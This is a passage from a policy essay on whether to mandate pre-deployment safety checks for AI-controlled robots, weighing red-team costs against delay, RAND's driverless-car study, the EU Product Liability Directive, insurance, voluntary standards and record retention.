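Here p is the chance that the check leads the maker to fix a serious defect it would otherwise have missed. H is the cost of the injuries the defect would have caused, C is the cost of the check, and D is the benefit lost while the check delays deployment.

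Suppose a company is about to sell 2,000 warehouse robots. All the numbers are invented. A missed defect would seriously injure 25 workers before the company fixed it, at $200,000 per injury, so H, the harm from a missed defect, is $5 million. The check costs $150,000 and has a 10% chance of finding such a defect. Each robot is worth $1,500 a year more than the current way of doing the job, counting the back injuries it prevents, so each month of delay costs $250,000.

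| Case | Average harm avoided | Check plus delay | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month's delay | $500,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
| Three months' delay | $500,000 | $900,000 | No |
| No delay | $500,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| One month, with a 5% chance of finding a defect | $250,000 | $400,000 | No |
| One month, with 200 robots | $50,000 | $175,000 | No |
| One month, with 20,000 robots | $5 million | $2.65 million | Yes |

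With a one-month delay, the check's benefits exceed its cost for fleets of more than 1,200 robots. With a two-month delay, they don't for any fleet, because each extra robot adds as much to the cost of waiting as to the harm avoided. The length of the delay therefore matters more than the assessor's fee. Testers can shorten the delay by working while the maker sets up its factory, but a shortage of assessors, like the one at Europe's notified bodies for medical devices, would lengthen it.

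The answer also depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured for robots. Red teams have found dangerous behaviour in most of the VLA-controlled robots they have studied, so 10% looks low for current models. If p were 50%, the check's benefits would exceed its costs even with a nine-month delay. But p includes only defects that the maker wouldn't have found by itself and can fix. We should also expect p to fall as makers learn to remove the common faults, so a regulator should review the requirement every few years.

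The inequality gives equal weight to a dollar lost by a warehouse owner and a dollar's worth of injury to a worker. A government might reasonably give the injury more weight, since the worker didn't choose the robot.

### The cost of waiting for safer cars

The best-known study of delay, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves's *The Enemy of Good* (RAND, 2017), compares two policies for driverless cars. One allows the cars onto the market once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other only once they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting didn't reduce total long-term deaths under any of the conditions the researchers tried, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

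In one example from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Americans can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than human drivers. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, people adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

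The result depends on the assumption that cars improve mainly through widespread use. If developers could make them much safer without selling them, the two policies might lead to similar numbers of deaths, but the researchers consider this implausible. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), the model's documentation, explains that the user supplies the rates of adoption and improvement and the model calculates the deaths, so its results are not forecasts. The researchers ran 500 combinations, so the conclusion doesn't rest on a single guess. Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and RAND states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

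The RAND study is a good argument against demanding perfection from robots, but a weaker one against testing them, because it assumes cars that are already safer than human drivers. Nobody has shown that a humanoid robot carrying hot water is safer than a person doing the same, and showing it would take the kind of evidence that a mandate would require. The RAND researchers acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had become safer than a human driver.

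RAND's example also involves a delay of 20 years, while a red-team test takes months. Even a short delay could do serious harm if it held back a whole technology. In the example, the cars launched in 2020 save an average of 22,000 lives a year, so delaying their launch and every later improvement by three months would lead to at least 5,500 more deaths by 2070. Checking each new model would do less harm, because people could keep buying the older ones.

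Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. Robot makers face the same risk of a backlash, which gives them a reason to want some checks.

### Suing the maker under the new EU law

If makers had to pay for every injury their robots caused, they would have a reason to weigh costs against harm themselves. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), moves in that direction. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

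The directive treats software as a product, so a company that sells a defective VLA can be liable alongside the robot's maker. A maker that can still send updates is also liable for defects in them and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. A robot can count as defective because of something it learned after sale. Companies can't use a contract to exclude this liability.

Suppose a home humanoid spills boiling water on Mia. Her family would first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and the court could then order the maker to hand over relevant evidence. The court would presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

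- The maker failed to hand over the evidence.
- The robot broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of injury.
- The injury came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the family may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the burn, is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive also covers the malicious visitor who persuades a robot to pour water over a child. If the robot was defective because it was too easy to trick, the visitor's part in the injury doesn't reduce what the maker owes the family. This gives makers a financial reason to red-team their robots, though the directive doesn't require them to.

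A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. A maker can't use the defence merely because it never looked for the defect. Published red-team studies should make the defence harder to use, because they show which failures a competent tester can find.

### When liability falls short

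A company can't lose more than it owns. In the example of the 20,000 warehouse robots, a missed defect would cause $50 million of harm. If the maker has only $10 million, a 10% chance of a defect gives it an expected loss of $1 million, not $5 million. If it must also bear the $2.65 million cost of the check and the delay, it will do better to skip the check, even though the check would benefit society.

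If a robot's maker can't pay compensation, an injured person needs someone else to pay. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the importer is also liable if the maker is based outside the EU. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but they don't have to. A maker that builds on a free model may have no supplier to share the cost of compensation, because the directive exempts free software developed outside a commercial activity.

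The directive doesn't cover some losses. Only individuals can claim, and not for property used exclusively for work, so a warehouse company couldn't use it to recover the cost of its crushed shelves. It may also not cover injuries caused by a prototype that nobody has sold or put into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a wider European debate about who should pay when AI systems cause harm during testing.

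A separate AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to sue for negligence, including when a business used an AI system badly. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That reply is less convincing for robots, because the omnibus stopped the AI Act's main safety requirements from applying directly to machinery.

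### Can insurers price a robot?

Compulsory insurance could solve the problem of makers that can't pay for the harm they cause. Insurers can also act as private inspectors. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the electrical laboratory that became UL, because faulty wiring was burning down buildings they had insured. An insurer that charged less for a well-tested robot would reward safety without a regulator having to write a test.

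To set a premium, an insurer has to know how often robots hurt people. Suppose 10,000 home robots cause seven serious injuries in their first year, and each claim costs €200,000. That comes to €140 per robot. But seven injuries are so few that the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from three to 14 a year, or €60 to €280 per robot. Car insurers can narrow the range with decades of crash records, but a robot insurer's figures could go out of date with each new model.

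Robots running the same software may also fail together. A car insurer can count on 10,000 drivers not making the same mistake on the same day, but a bad update or a shared encryption key could affect 10,000 robots at once. The insurer would probably cap its total payout or refuse to cover such events, and victims' compensation would again depend on the maker's assets.

The Product Liability Directive doesn't require makers to buy insurance, but the Commission must report by December 2030 on whether product liability insurance is available. If a government made insurance compulsory before insurers were willing to sell it, small makers might have to leave the market, and insurers would in effect decide which robots people could buy.

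Compulsory reports of injuries and hours of use would help insurers set prices, particularly if the reports covered every maker, because each insurer otherwise sees only its own customers' claims. Insurers also need access to test results. Without them, they will charge careful and careless makers similar premiums, which gives neither much reason to improve.

### Who follows a voluntary standard?

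Many companies pay for outside checks that no law requires. Under the old EU machinery rules, makers of high-risk machines could assess their own products if they followed the right standards, yet about half of the assessments involved an outside body. Demand for these bodies didn't suddenly fall when lawmakers removed an earlier requirement to use them. Companies told the Commission that they used outside assessors to protect their reputations and reassure customers.

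This is good evidence that voluntary checking can survive where buyers understand the risks. A factory can refuse to buy from a supplier that has no certificate. A parent choosing a humanoid robot for the home is less likely to know which certificate to ask for. The half of makers that don't volunteer may also include those that most need checking.

The EU's alert system for dangerous products listed 138 machinery products between 2017 and the assessment, and 60 of them, including circular saws and vehicle lifts, were in the high-risk categories. The Commission couldn't find out how many accidents these products had caused, so the figures don't show that outside checks would have prevented injuries. In an opinion survey, 94% of respondents considered the law effective at protecting users when makers used type examination, compared with 83% when they used self-assessment.

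American workplace rules generally require electrical equipment to be approved by a recognised testing laboratory. Agility presents its Digit robot's approval as evidence of its commitment to safety, but the approval is weak evidence of what the company would do without a mandate.

The company is also helping to write the main standard for walking robots, which ISO hasn't yet published. According to Tech Briefs, the American delegation's leadership group includes an Agility employee, who is the project leader, and someone from Boston Dynamics. As with China's planned ethics standard, companies are helping to write the rules for their own robots.

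The Commission's assessment warns that standards are often a compromise that meets only the strict minimum in the law. National governments therefore argued that the law had to state a requirement before a standard would address it properly. On this view, a voluntary American standard for home robots would demand little, because there would be very little law for it to meet.

One company's caution doesn't bind its competitors. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has said that humanoids still have to work in areas kept clear of people, according to OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO*. Meanwhile, 1X is marketing a humanoid for homes. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Agility said the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data". A compulsory safety case would require every maker to provide one.

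### The records a court would need

Records can help makers as well as victims. Osborne Clarke advises robot companies that test evidence will help them rebut a presumption that their product was defective. But a maker can hand over only the evidence it has. If it never tested the robot near children, Mia's family would have no test report to use against it, and the court couldn't penalise it for hiding one.

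The EU's two laws also set time limits that don't match. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and must normally sue within ten years of the robot going on sale. But the Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data on a learning robot's safety decisions for only one year. By the time Mia's family found a lawyer, the maker could have lawfully deleted the data that explained why the robot failed to stop.

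A robot law could require makers to keep the recordings and software version from any serious injury for ten years, with limits on who may see them. Storing a few minutes of data costs far less than a €25,000 assessment and doesn't delay a sale. To discourage makers from discarding damaging records, the law could let courts presume a defect whenever a required record is missing.
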